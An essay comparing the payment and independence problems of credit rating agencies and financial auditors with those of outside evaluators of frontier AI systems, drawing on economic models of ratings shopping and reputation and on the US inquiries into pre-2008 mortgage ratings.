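# Credit rating agencies and financial auditors as precedents for the independence of AI evaluators

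## Who pays the assessor, and what independence means

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, and auditors judge whether companies' accounts are fair. Investors rely on both, but the company being assessed normally pays for the assessment. Two episodes have damaged that arrangement's reputation. The rating agencies gave their highest grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008, and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company, in the years before it went bankrupt in 2001. Companies that build advanced AI systems now give outside evaluators access too, on terms the companies heavily influence. People who argue about who should choose and pay those evaluators often cite the history of finance.

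Credit rating, auditing and AI evaluation each involve a firm, an outside assessor that judges the firm or its product, and people who act on the judgement. For example, a small pension fund that buys a company's bond is lending the company money, so it wants to know whether it will be repaid. Large banks and insurers can research that themselves. Small institutions and private investors mostly can't, as White explains in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (2013), so they rely on a specialist who does the research once for everybody. Sound borrowers also benefit, because a trusted specialist can distinguish them from risky ones.

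Investors paid for credit ratings for about sixty years, but information is hard to sell. *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2017) cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 point that a buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth before seeing it, and has no reason to pay afterward. It is also hard to keep ratings from people who haven't paid, because subscribers trade on what they learn and the bond's price then reveals it. The firm issuing the bond is a much easier customer, because it is a single buyer and wants the rating published, at least if the rating is good. With AI, the people who depend on the assessment may not be anyone's customers. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of policing software, whose makers attend to the police who use it, while the community that lives with the results may want something quite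 different.

### What the three kinds of assessor state

A credit rating is a forecast in the form of a letter grade. Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades run from AAA, for an issuer with an "extremely strong capacity to meet financial commitments", down to D, for one that has defaulted. The most important line in practice is between BBB−, the lowest "investment grade", and BB+, the highest "junk" grade. If S&P rates a railway's bond BBB−, it expects the railway to pay, but with much less margin than an AAA borrower has. S&P's grades reflect the probability of default, while those of Moody's and Fitch, the other two large agencies, also reflect how much lenders would lose in a default.

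An audit opinion concerns the past. The auditor tests a sample of the company's records and then states whether, in its opinion, the accounts present the company's position fairly. Accountants replaced "we certify" with "in our opinion" in the early 1930s, according to Wiesen's *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (1978). Wiesen quotes George O. May, the senior partner of Price Waterhouse, on the typical balance-sheet entry for land, buildings, plant and machinery at cost. May said that what counts as cost is often a difficult matter of opinion, even though the entry looks like a plain fact. Sangiorgi and Spatt argue that rating agencies evaluate future risks, while auditors confirm actual performance and so have little to disagree about. May's example suggests that the difference is smaller than that, and that a client can dispute an auditor's judgments as well as a rating agency's.

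AI evaluation had no comparable standard by early 2026. Evaluators typically give a model tasks and measure how it performs. To assess the risk of cyberattacks, for example, they might count how many hacking exercises it completes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much broader audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims against non-public evidence, including model internals, training processes and staff interviews, and would examine the company as well as the model.

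An evaluation's findings depend on what somebody thought to measure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition products for years without comparing error rates across demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, that changed only after an outside audit called Gender Shades, and Asian and African American people turned out to be up to 100 times as likely as white men to be misidentified.

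### How borrowers came to pay for their own ratings

John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909, in a manual on American railroad bonds that he sold to investors. Competitors followed between 1916 and 1924, and they also charged investors. No law required anyone to consult the manuals, but *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that bond yields moved in response to the ratings, so the ratings were evidently valuable.

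Around 1970 Moody's began charging issuers, the borrowers who sell the bonds, for its ratings. S&P did the same in July 1974, according to *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011). The usual explanation is that investors could photocopy a rating manual instead of buying it. The agencies also maintained that subscriptions no longer covered the staff needed to follow larger and more complicated markets. Under the issuer-pays model, an agency in effect charges everybody who uses the rating, because issuers pass the fee on through the bonds they sell.

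Bush (2022), in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, adds a reason related to quality. When the agencies relied on public documents, their ratings were no better than other measures of credit risk, but issuers who paid for a rating would also share confidential information. US law later protected this access. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, barred companies from tipping off favoured outsiders in 2000, it exempted the rating agencies, and the exemption lasted until 2010.

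Evidence from the 1970s doesn't rule out the suspicion that rating agencies give better grades to customers who pay them. Jiang and colleagues found that S&P had been giving lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds, and that the gap closed once S&P, like Moody's, charged issuers. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a more favourable reading of the same change, finding that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timelier predictors of default relative to agencies paid by investors. Both findings can be true, because an agency may learn more from a client and also rate it more leniently.

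Investor-pays also created bad incentives. Sangiorgi and Spatt point out that an agency funded by subscriptions profits from keeping its findings out of market prices, whereas an issuer-paid agency can publish to everyone at once. They count this as an advantage of the present system. By 2011, according to Bush's figures, issuer-pays accounted for 99 per cent of outstanding ratings from agencies officially recognised in the United States.

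That recognition goes back to June 1975, when the SEC brought ratings into its net capital rule. The rule sets how much capital securities firms must hold against losses, and the change let them hold less against bonds rated highly by a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", or NRSRO. The SEC did not define the phrase. Its staff decided that S&P, Moody's and Fitch qualified and let in four more agencies by 2000, an approach that the Congressional Research Service (2024) sums up as "we know it when we see it". The SEC proposed a definition in 1997 but then took no action, according to a letter it wrote in 2003. Congress legislated in 2006. In March 2024 there were ten NRSROs, and the original three still took 91 per cent of the revenue.

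Once ratings had legal force, an issuer could be paying for a good rating because it needed one to reach regulated buyers, even if those buyers privately doubted it. White traces the practice of giving ratings legal force to 1936 rules for banks, and argues that it guaranteed the agencies an audience however good or bad their work was. White would therefore reduce the legal role of ratings instead of regulating the agencies more heavily. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 attempted both, though its order to remove ratings from regulations applied only to federal regulators.

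### Compulsory audits at the client's expense

American companies were buying audits well before any statute required them. In 1933 Colonel Arthur Carter, president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants, told a Senate committee that 85 per cent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had independent audits. After the crash of 1929, the committee was considering a bill to have government auditors examine companies that sold securities to the public. Carter argued that private accountants knew the businesses and could do the job faster and more cheaply. He answered "Our conscience" when Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the auditors.

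The committee abandoned the idea of using government auditors. The Securities Act of 1933 instead required "an independent public or certified accountant" to attest to the figures. The SEC Historical Society's *431 Days* observes that this was a boon for the profession. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 extended the requirement to annual reports. Companies continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

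Wiesen found very little deliberation in the hearings, though the SEC later said that all this had been deliberated at length. The senators asked many questions about cost (Carter put the average company's bill at $500 to $700 a year) but hardly touched on independence, even though a government corps of auditors would have spared companies from paying their auditors directly. Carter did explain that a company's own controller was not independent, because the controller was an employee and took orders from superiors. Nobody asked whether a fee might give a company similar influence over an outside auditor. When Robert Healy, chief counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, told senators in 1934 that accountants should perhaps report to shareholders instead of directors, the chairman answered that the committee had enough to deal with. The acts therefore don't show that Congress considered client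 payment and judged it harmless.

The 1933 Act made auditors liable to investors for misstatements, and Wiesen thinks legislators could have expected this to make auditors more willing to resist pressure from their clients. Rating agencies long avoided comparable liability because courts treated their ratings as opinions with the same protection as journalism.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

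Accountants use "independence" in two senses. Independence in fact is an assessor's actual freedom from bias. Independence in appearance is the absence of ties that would make an informed outsider doubt that freedom. An auditor with a lucrative consulting contract may still judge the client's accounts honestly, and one with no such contract may defer to a client of twenty years out of habit. Because outsiders can't inspect an auditor's state of mind, the rules mostly address the auditor's ties to the client.

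Where to draw the line is still disputed. Three American bodies set rules on it: the SEC, the accountants' professional institute, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. The SEC loosened its rules in 2020, and its next chair soon called auditor independence a "perennial problem area", as *Auditor Independence* (2024) recounts.

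Auditors are expected to be independent of the clients who pay them. In the Arthur Young case of 1984, the Supreme Court called the auditor a "public watchdog" who must "maintain total independence from the client at all times". Yet, as a board member noted in the PCAOB's 2010 *Remarks to the Council of Institutional Investors Informal Accounting and Auditing Group*, a company can raise money from the public without hiring a lawyer or an underwriter, but not without hiring an accountant. POGO's *Accounting’s Big Lie* concludes that an auditor whom the client picks, pays and can dismiss is dependent, and that the government should stop pretending otherwise. That conclusion is hard to rebut if independence is judged by appearance, but only evidence about their work can show whether such auditors are actually biased, and by how much.

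### Five channels of pressure

A firm can pressure its assessor through fees, the choice of assessor, side business, future jobs, and control of access and publication. Reforms often address only one of these, so it helps to consider them separately.

Fees matter most to an assessor with few clients. Wiesen notes that small accounting firms may depend on one or two clients for survival, as may small local offices of large firms. Paying the assessor is separate from choosing it, since a regulator could assign an assessor and still bill the company being assessed. A company that chooses its own assessor can shop for ratings by collecting several opinions and using only the most favourable. Sangiorgi and Spatt stress that shopping skews the published ratings even if every agency is honest, because the low ratings are never published. Inflation, by contrast, occurs when an agency rates more favourably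 than its evidence supports in order to win the work. Making issuers disclose every preliminary rating would remove the bias from shopping but would not directly address inflation.

Side business means the other services an assessor sells, or hopes to sell, to the firm it assesses. Arthur Andersen earned more from Enron for consulting and other non-audit work than for the audit, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*. Even the prospect of such work may lower the quality of an assessment. Raji and colleagues cite research in which auditors did poorer work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services later, though they also report a study of takeover advice in which cross-selling did not reduce quality.

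Job moves between evaluators and developers can compromise independence even when no money passes between the organisations. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to be agreeable now, and one who has just left a developer may be judging former colleagues. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods, which are compulsory waits, for moves in both directions.

Control of access and publication is the oldest, or nearly the oldest, of the five grievances. In 1938 it emerged that managers of the drugs company McKesson & Robbins, led by its president, had fraudulently overstated its assets by about $20 million. The company's auditor, Price Waterhouse, had not checked the stock in the warehouses. It argued that the president had set the scope of the audit, a defence that a board member quotes in the PCAOB's *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*.

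A milder version has already happened in AI. HireVue, which sells automated job-interview software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. Raji and colleagues report that the review covered the documentation for a single candidate assessment and included no independent test of HireVue's data or models. HireVue handled the publicity, and anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Paying ORCAA from a neutral fund would not by itself have changed any of this, because an evaluator who takes no money from a developer still has to ask the developer for access.

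### The comparison with AI

In 2022, when debate about AI audits was mostly about hiring tools, facial recognition and online advertising, Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields including finance, environmental protection and health care. They concluded that the firm under audit should ideally neither select nor directly pay its auditor. A regulator or accreditation body could choose the auditor, or a central fund could pay. They argue that an outside audit may do no more than an internal one if the firm picks and pays the auditor and decides the scope and access, and little happens after the report. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues argued that frontier AI developers face less outside scrutiny than food suppliers or publishers of financial statements, and that letting companies assess themselves has a poor record in other industries. They recommend that AI adopt the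 safeguards those industries use: disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that prevent shopping for auditors, and a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors".

The later paper is more cautious about payment. Brundage and colleagues want a market of private auditors, both commercial and non-profit. They call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the developer but do not require one. Several of them work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, so they know the practical difficulties first-hand and have a stake in how the market for evaluation develops.

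## Theory: when a paid assessor has reason to be honest

Rating agencies and audit firms have a standard answer to the charge that a client can buy a good opinion. Clients pay for an opinion because outsiders believe it, so an assessor that sells one false opinion puts its later business at risk. The argument fits in one line. Let *g* be what the assessor gains from one undeservedly favourable finding, *p* the chance that outsiders catch and punish it, and *V* the value of the future business it would then lose. Inflation pays when

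*g* > *p* × *V*

Suppose a favourable rating earns an agency $0.5 million that an honest one would not, and the agency would lose future business worth $8 million if outsiders caught it. If the chance of being caught, *p*, is 5 per cent, the expected loss is $0.4 million and inflating the rating is profitable. At 10 per cent the expected loss is $0.8 million, and the agency does better to be honest. The break-even point is 6.25 per cent. The agency has sixteen times as much to lose as to gain in all these cases, so we can't tell whether a valuable reputation will keep it honest without some idea of *p*.

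### Trusting investors and booms

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) presents the best-known model of this kind. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad ones can default. The agency privately receives an imperfect signal about which kind it is and proposes a rating, which the issuer can then buy and publish. No issuer buys a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only if it proposes a good one. If the investment later defaults, investors learn whether the rating matched the agency's signal. They forgive an honest mistake, but if the agency lied, they ignore its ratings from then on.

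In this set-up, *p* is the chance that the agency's private doubts were right, multiplied by the chance that a bad investment defaults. If the agency's signal is right 80 per cent of the time and 10 per cent of bad investments default, a lie has an 8 per cent chance of being exposed. With the figures above, that is enough to keep the agency honest. If good times halve the default rate, the chance of exposure drops to 4 per cent and the same agency inflates its ratings, though its character and fees have not changed.

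Booms also raise *g*. Bolton and colleagues divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the agency's incentives, and trusting ones, who take ratings at face value. A pension fund manager whose pay barely depends on how the bonds perform, for example, has little reason to check them, especially when the bonds are complicated and checking takes a lot of work. If every investor were sophisticated, inflated ratings would persuade nobody and issuers would not pay for them. The more trusting investors there are, the more an inflated rating is worth, and Bolton and colleagues expect more of them in good times, when checking seems less necessary. They also find that large issuers and repeat customers tempt an agency more because they bring more fees. Better rating methods have a mixed effect. Trusting investors will pay more for a bond if they think its rating is precise, but the agency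 is also more likely to know when it is lying and so to be exposed.

The value of a reputation can also fall. In a two-period version of the model, the agency inflates ratings in the first period whenever it values future business less than current business, as it would towards the end of a boom. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, by Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, lets the value of reputation vary with fee income, default rates, competition for analysts and expectations about the future, and also concludes that ratings are less accurate in booms.

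### When one product supplies most of the income

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested the agencies' defence that lax ratings would have put their reputations at too much risk. They found that this defence holds only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, there is always some probability that the agency is too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate ratings. Bolton and colleagues describe the result as showing that reputation can move in cycles, in which the agency earns trust by reporting accurately and then uses it to sell inflated ratings.

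A better reputation makes an agency less honest because investors believe its ratings, which makes an inflated rating more valuable. Other lines of business help because they add to *V* without adding to *g*. An agency that earns most of its money from ordinary company bonds would endanger that income by misrating a few mortgage securities, whereas an agency that depends on mortgage securities has much less outside business to protect. On this reasoning, an AI evaluator with only a handful of possible customers has a weak incentive to be honest, even if its staff are sincere.

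Mathis and colleagues therefore propose a "platform-pays" model, in which issuers would deal with a central platform instead of hiring their own agency. This would reduce *g* directly, because a lenient agency could no longer expect to win the issuer's next deal.

Economists disagree about whether reputation fails. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley model a market in which reputation keeps issuer-paid ratings sound, apart from some distortion that arises because buyers of ratings need not reveal them. They blame the use of ratings in regulation more than the payment arrangement. White's point about the legal role of ratings fits this view, since an agency loses less when it is caught inflating ratings if the law guarantees it an audience. The disagreement is about the size of *V*, particularly how much of it depends on investors' trust, which theory alone can't settle.

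### Why a second agency may make things worse

Competition normally disciplines a seller who cheats because customers can go elsewhere, but a rating agency's customer is the issuer, not the investor who relies on the rating. Bolton and colleagues found that a market with two agencies produces worse results overall than a market with one, if the agencies behave honestly in both cases. Two ratings contain more information than one, but when the agencies disagree, the issuer can buy the good rating and leave the bad one unpublished, and trusting investors then pay too much.

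The exception is that two honest agencies are better than one that inflates, because inflation does more damage in the model than shopping does. Competition might make agencies honest, since a second good rating adds less than the first and each agency can charge less for it, which lowers *g*. But lower fees also reduce future profits, which lowers *V*. Sangiorgi and Spatt describe the same opposing effects, in which competing agencies care how their reputations compare but lower fees leave them with less to protect.

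The finding that competition does harm depends on the setting. In 2007 the same three economists had modelled banks that advise investors about the banks' own products, and there competition unambiguously reduced the incentive to mislead. They attribute the difference partly to the fact that an issuer may want ratings from both agencies, so the agencies are not always rivals, and partly to the trusting investors. The lesson for reformers is that adding assessors is risky when the assessed firm can choose which opinions anyone sees.

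### Honest opinions, selectively published

Issuers that shop for ratings can inflate them even when the agencies are honest. Suppose two agencies rate a bond, and each is as likely to be too generous as too harsh. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one notch (one step on the rating scale, such as from BBB to BBB+). If the issuer publishes only the higher rating, that rating will be too generous by about 0.56 notches on average.

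The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. Over many bonds the average error is zero, but the gap between the two errors averages 1.13 notches, so the published rating is on average 0.56 notches too high (exactly 1/√π). If the issuer can pick the best of three ratings, the average overstatement rises to 0.85 notches. Every agency in the example is unbiased, and an inspector checking each agency's files would find nothing wrong.

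The bias grows in proportion to the agencies' disagreement. If the standard deviation were a tenth of a notch, the higher of two ratings would be only about a twentieth of a notch too high. The bias also shrinks if the agencies tend to make the same mistakes. A correlation of 0.75 between their errors halves it. In the extreme case where they all rely on the same wrong assumption about house prices, every rating is wrong, but the issuer gains nothing by shopping for a higher one.

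Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, used this link between disagreement and bias to explain why ratings inflation became a widespread complaint only after 2007, even though issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. They define a complex asset as one that agencies find harder to rate consistently. An issuer with two ratings can publish both, which makes investors less uncertain and so leads cautious investors to pay more, or hide the lower one, which makes the asset look better. The issuer gains little by hiding a rating when the two nearly agree, but hides the lower one when they are far apart.

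On this account, the mix of assets on sale is what changed. Issuers sold less than $10 billion of structured-finance collateralised debt obligations, which pool other asset-backed debts and divide the payments into layers of differing risk, in 2000 and nearly $200 billion in 2006. An issuer who plans to shop for ratings may also prefer a more complicated product, because it will draw a wider spread of opinions. But if ratings become noisy enough, investors disregard them and issuers stop buying them, so the bias is worst for products that experts disagree about but investors still think can be rated.

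All this depends on investors failing to correct for the hidden ratings. An investor who knew that the issuer had sought two opinions could discount the published one. Skreta and Veldkamp assume that investors don't, and they reasonably justify this by noting that past ratings were mostly of simple assets, for which shopping had made little difference, so investors had no reason to suspect it. If investors did become suspicious, they would treat a missing rating as a bad one, and issuers would have to publish everything. The assumption is easier to defend for a new market than for one that has already had a scandal. AI evaluation is a new market, with no common standard to keep results close together, so a developer that commissioned three evaluations and published only the most favorable could mislead readers in the same way.

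### Paying in advance

In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, the attorney general of New York, reached an agreement with the three large agencies that issuers would pay for ratings up front, whatever the result. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, this removes the agencies' incentive to inflate ratings but doesn't stop issuers from withholding bad ones. If agencies must also disclose every rating an issuer has paid for, the outcome in the model is the best that the agencies' information allows.

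But if careful analysis is expensive and nobody can check how careful it was, an agency that has already been paid does as little as possible, and issuers who foresee this stop hiring it. Bolton and colleagues therefore also want someone to oversee the agencies' methods. A contingent fee has its faults, but it does reward an agency for having methods that investors respect.

Skreta and Veldkamp doubt that compulsory disclosure would work well in practice. An agency can give informal advice without calling it a rating, and an issuer who dislikes a proposed rating can alter the product slightly so that the rating no longer applies. Paying in advance for this year's rating is also an incomplete remedy, because the agency knows the issuer will choose again next year.

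### Auditors and their other clients

An auditor usually keeps a client for years, so the client's main threat is dismissal. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) and a companion paper explain how this gives the client power and why a large audit firm might resist it. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out how the client gains this power. A first audit is expensive because the auditor has to learn the business. Firms compete for the client by bidding less than the first audit costs them, which accountants call low-balling, and recover the loss from later fees.

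Suppose the first audit costs $1.3 million, later ones cost $0.8 million, and the fee is always $0.9 million. Ignoring interest, the auditor loses $0.4 million in the first year and needs four more years, at $0.1 million a year, to recover it. A client who threatens to leave after the first year therefore puts $0.4 million of future income at risk. Economists call this income a client-specific quasi-rent, because it looks like pure profit once the initial cost is sunk and the auditor can earn it only from that client.

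DeAngelo argued that an auditor's other clients act as a bond for good behaviour. If an audit firm has 100 clients, each worth $0.4 million in future income, then helping one of them hide a loss keeps that client's $0.4 million but risks $39.6 million from the others. A chance of exposure of just over 1 per cent is enough to deter the firm. A firm with only two such clients risks no more than it keeps, so almost any chance of escaping detection makes helping worthwhile. DeAngelo concluded that larger audit firms should be more independent. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, also treats the spread of fee income across clients as the key private safeguard, and Mathis and colleagues' condition on rating agencies is closely related.

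Simunic and Stein were not persuaded by parts of DeAngelo's argument. The mechanism starts from a significant learning curve in auditing, which nobody had demonstrated as of 1986. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Having many other clients gives an auditor a reason to report a breach, but Simunic and Stein found the connection with discovering one very vague.

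A more practical objection is that even in a firm with thousands of clients, local offices negotiate with the clients and sign the reports. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) measured how much these offices depended on individual clients, using clients' sales as a stand-in for fees. The largest client of each of the five biggest American audit firms made up less than 0.2 per cent of the firm's total, but the average client made up about 8 per cent of a local office's total. Some offices had a single listed client. Losing a large client could mean staff cuts and lower pay for the office's partners, so a client too small to matter to the firm's head office might matter a great deal to the person signing its audit report.

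The partner in that office gets most of the benefit from keeping the client but bears only part of the damage from a scandal, which falls on the whole firm. However, a mistake does more damage when the client is large. Reynolds and Francis point out that a lawsuit over a 10 per cent fall in the market value of General Motors would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any of the five firms. They found no sign that offices favoured their large clients, and took this as evidence that fear for reputation outweighed dependence on fees. The office-level objection is sound in theory, but it doesn't settle which of the two pressures is stronger.

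### The case for letting the issuer pay

If investors paid for ratings, issuers would have no fee to withhold, but it is hard to get investors to pay. A rating costs the same to produce for one reader as for a hundred, so the price for each investor depends on how many others buy. Suppose a rating costs $1 million to produce and each of 100 investors would gain $50,000 from it. If all of them subscribe, each pays $10,000. If only one does, that investor would have to pay the full $1 million. Nobody will subscribe unless at least 19 others do too, so the market can remain without subscribers even though the rating would be worth a total of $5 million to investors.

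Skreta and Veldkamp derive this kind of collapse from a standard model of information in markets. It is more likely when investors can free ride by inferring the information from bond prices. It is less likely when the buyers are large institutions that would find the information worth buying even if no one else bought it, and most buyers of complex credit products were institutions. Skreta and Veldkamp see a choice between more information and more reliable information, and conclude that a biased rating everyone can read may be better than no rating.

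Investors have conflicts of interest too. Some funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds. If such a fund thinks a junk bond is good value, an inflated rating lets it buy the bond, and Skreta and Veldkamp show that the fund is always better off with the inflated rating than with the honest one. They expect little effect on prices, because the fund still uses everything it knows when deciding what to bid. The inflated rating would harm the people the rule was meant to protect, such as pensioners whose fund now holds riskier bonds than the rule allows. Investors who pay for ratings could therefore press the agency to inflate them.

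Access to issuers' confidential information is another advantage of the issuer-pays model, but it is hard to separate from the conflict of interest. Sangiorgi and Spatt observe that an agency may want to look tough to investors and lenient to issuers, and a company has more reason to share confidential information with an agency it considers lenient. An assessor without access may have little to report, although it is in no danger of being captured.

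### What the payer wants measured

Most of this theory treats a rating as a measurement that can be accurate or inflated. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings*, argue that the payer also influences what the assessor measures. In their model, a firm's value depends on circumstances nobody controls and on the effort of an insider such as its founder. The agency sees a noisy signal of each and chooses how to weight the two signals in a single rating.

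Investors want to know about the firm's circumstances. They can already work out how hard the founder has reason to try, so a signal of effort gives them nothing to trade on, and an investor-paid rating puts no weight on it. But if the share price doesn't respond to effort, a founder who may have to sell early has less reason to work hard, because the work mostly benefits whoever owns the shares later. A rating that reflects effort raises the price when the founder works harder, so the founder does work harder, and the firm is willing to pay for such a rating.

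The agency can't rate effort alone, because investors think they already know it and would ignore the rating. It has to mix the two signals. If the variance of the circumstances is three times that of the noise in either signal, the firm-paid rating puts two-thirds of its weight on effort. Each extra unit of effort then raises the expected share price by 0.75 units when the rating is public. If uncertainty is even greater, the agency can design a rating that makes a founder who plans to leave soon work as hard as one who will stay.

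Chaigneau and Sahuguet extend this to credit ratings, where a borrower's reward for effort is cheaper refinancing. They warn that forcing agencies to work for investors could improve information about risks borrowers can't control, but remove a reason for borrowers to reduce the risks they can. In their main model, even the threat of a new competitor can weaken borrowers' effort, because the existing agency tries to keep the competitor out by shifting its rating towards what investors want.

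This argument supports firm-paid assessment, but it avoids the original complaint by assuming that the agency commits to a method in advance and then applies it faithfully. Chaigneau and Sahuguet defend that assumption partly by pointing to the agency's concern for its reputation, so their case for issuer-pays is only as strong as that reputation argument. They also warn that two honest assessors with different customers may report on different things, and that warning still stands. A developer might pay for an evaluation that rewards its safety work, while an insurer or a government might care only about how dangerous the finished model is.

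### What the models take for granted

Nobody has a good estimate of *p* in the inequality at the start of this section. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied, an assumption they call "somewhat extreme". In practice an AAA bond may default because the agency lied, because its method was poor, or because it was one of the rare defaults that an AAA rating allows for. The harder it is to tell these apart, the lower *p* is, and the less reputation can do to keep an assessor honest. Bolton and colleagues' main model also takes the cost of a lost reputation as given, so it can't explain how much business an agency would lose.

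The models also mostly treat leniency as a decision in which someone at the agency weighs a gain against a risk. An auditor who has come to like a client and sincerely gives it the benefit of the doubt isn't weighing the two, so a heavier penalty might not change the auditor's mind.

A model also cannot show which mechanism produced a particular set of ratings that turned out too high. Deliberate inflation, issuers shopping among honest agencies, and a mistake shared by all the agencies can each give a bond the same undeserved grade. The cause matters for reform because compulsory disclosure would do nothing about a shared mistake.

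## The official inquiries into credit ratings before 2008

By 2008 it was clear that thousands of mortgage ratings had been too high. Finding out why required access to the agencies' emails, models and staff, which three American inquiries obtained. SEC staff examined Moody's, S&P and Fitch for ten months and published a summary in July 2008. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a ten-member panel created by Congress, used Moody's as its case study and reported in January 2011. It interviewed more than 700 witnesses and held 19 days of hearings, according to National Mortgage Professional's *FCIC Report*. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* in April 2011 after two years' work. It studied Moody's and S&P but, as Insurance Journal (2011) noted, left out Fitch.

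### How subprime mortgages became AAA securities

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with poor credit records. The rating agencies would not have rated any single one AAA, but they gave that rating to claims on pools of thousands. An investment bank bought the loans, put them in a trust and sold bonds backed by the borrowers' monthly payments. These bonds, called residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS), were divided into layers, or tranches. The top tranche was paid first, while losses fell on the bottom tranche first and then on those above it.

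Suppose a bank pools $100 million of subprime loans. The top $80 million is rated AAA, the next $12 million AA or A, and the next $4 million BBB. The last $4 million is unrated and takes the first losses. If defaults cost the pool $3 million, only the unrated layer loses money. If they cost $8 million, the unrated and BBB layers are wiped out. The AAA investors lose money only if losses exceed $20 million. In real subprime deals, the AAA share was usually between 80 and 95 per cent.

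The agency's main decision was how large that cushion had to be. Its model estimated how much the pool might lose in a bad housing market, and the bank sized the layers to fit. AAA bonds sold for more than lower-rated ones, so the bank made more money with every dollar it moved from the cushion into the top layer. Banks therefore had reason to argue over a single percentage point of required cushion, and a bank that disliked one agency's answer could ask another.

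The BBB layers were hard to sell, so bankers "created the investor", as one of them put it. This was the collateralised debt obligation (CDO), which bought BBB and A layers from many RMBS, pooled them and issued new layers. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Commission's report, puts the AAA share of these new securities at about 80 per cent. In one 2006 example, Kleros Real Estate Funding III, about 61 per cent of the mortgage securities in the pool were rated A or lower, yet about 88 per cent of the bonds it issued were rated AAA. At least half of its lower layers then went into other CDOs, where agencies rated securities backed by the same mortgages a third time.

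Banks and rating agencies justified this by citing diversification. They believed that if one BBB security went bad, another had only a very small chance of going bad at the same time.

### How the error reached the top layer

Suppose a CDO buys the $4 million BBB layer from each of ten pools like the one above, each in a different part of the country. For simplicity, each BBB layer has a 5 per cent chance of losing everything and otherwise pays in full. The CDO has $40 million of assets. Its own lower layers, worth $12 million, can absorb three failures, and the remaining $28 million gets an AAA rating. If the ten BBB layers fail independently, the chance of four or more failures is about 0.1 per cent.

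Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that house prices fall nationwide. Each layer has a 32 per cent chance of failing if they do and a 2 per cent chance if they don't. A single layer's overall chance of failure is still 5 per cent, so an analyst checking its BBB rating would find nothing wrong. But the chance of four or more failures is now about 4 per cent, roughly forty times what the model predicted, and the CDO's AAA bonds bear all of that extra risk.

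Thin layers add to the danger. If a downturn cost every pool $9 million, all ten of the original AAA layers would survive, each with $11 million of cushion left. But all ten BBB layers would be worthless, and so would the whole CDO, including the part rated AAA.

The mortgages behind the collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) were much alike. About three-quarters dated from 2005 and 2006, and borrowers in different regions defaulted together. Moody's CDO analysts generally accepted the existing ratings of the underlying residential mortgage-backed securities and did not examine the loans, so a mistake in those ratings carried over into the CDO ratings.

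### Evidence of pressure

The three large agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations traced most of the increase to complex products. At Moody's, revenue from rating such products grew by 523 per cent between 1998 and 2007, according to HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. Mathis and colleagues expected reputation to fail as a check on an agency when one product line supplied much of its income, and these conditions were close to that case.

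Mark Froeba, a former senior vice president at Moody's, told the Commission that the company's managers "deliberately engineered a change to its culture" to protect market share and revenue (testimony reproduced in New Economic Perspectives' *Moody's Business*, 2010). He testified that analysts most feared getting a rating wrong when he joined in 1997, but that by the time he left they most feared being blamed for lost revenue or an unhappy client. Managers watched market share closely. In October 2007, three months after the mass downgrades began, one of them asked colleagues whether to worry that Moody's had rated only 94 per cent of recent CDO deals, down from more than 98 per cent.

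Banks also tried to influence which analysts worked on their deals. Richard Michalek, a former Moody's analyst with a reputation for reading documents closely, testified that two banks had asked for someone else. A third praised his thorough work and suggested that he be "given a rest".

The S&P emails are more specific about the ratings themselves. In May 2004, an S&P employee reported losing a large mortgage deal to Moody's because S&P had required a much larger cushion against losses. That August, another employee wrote about a meeting to discuss adjusting the criteria for some CDOs because of "the ongoing threat of losing deals". The Center for Public Integrity's *Yielding to Wall Street, raters ‘drink the Kool-Aid’* quotes a description of the raters as "beholden" to the investment banks.

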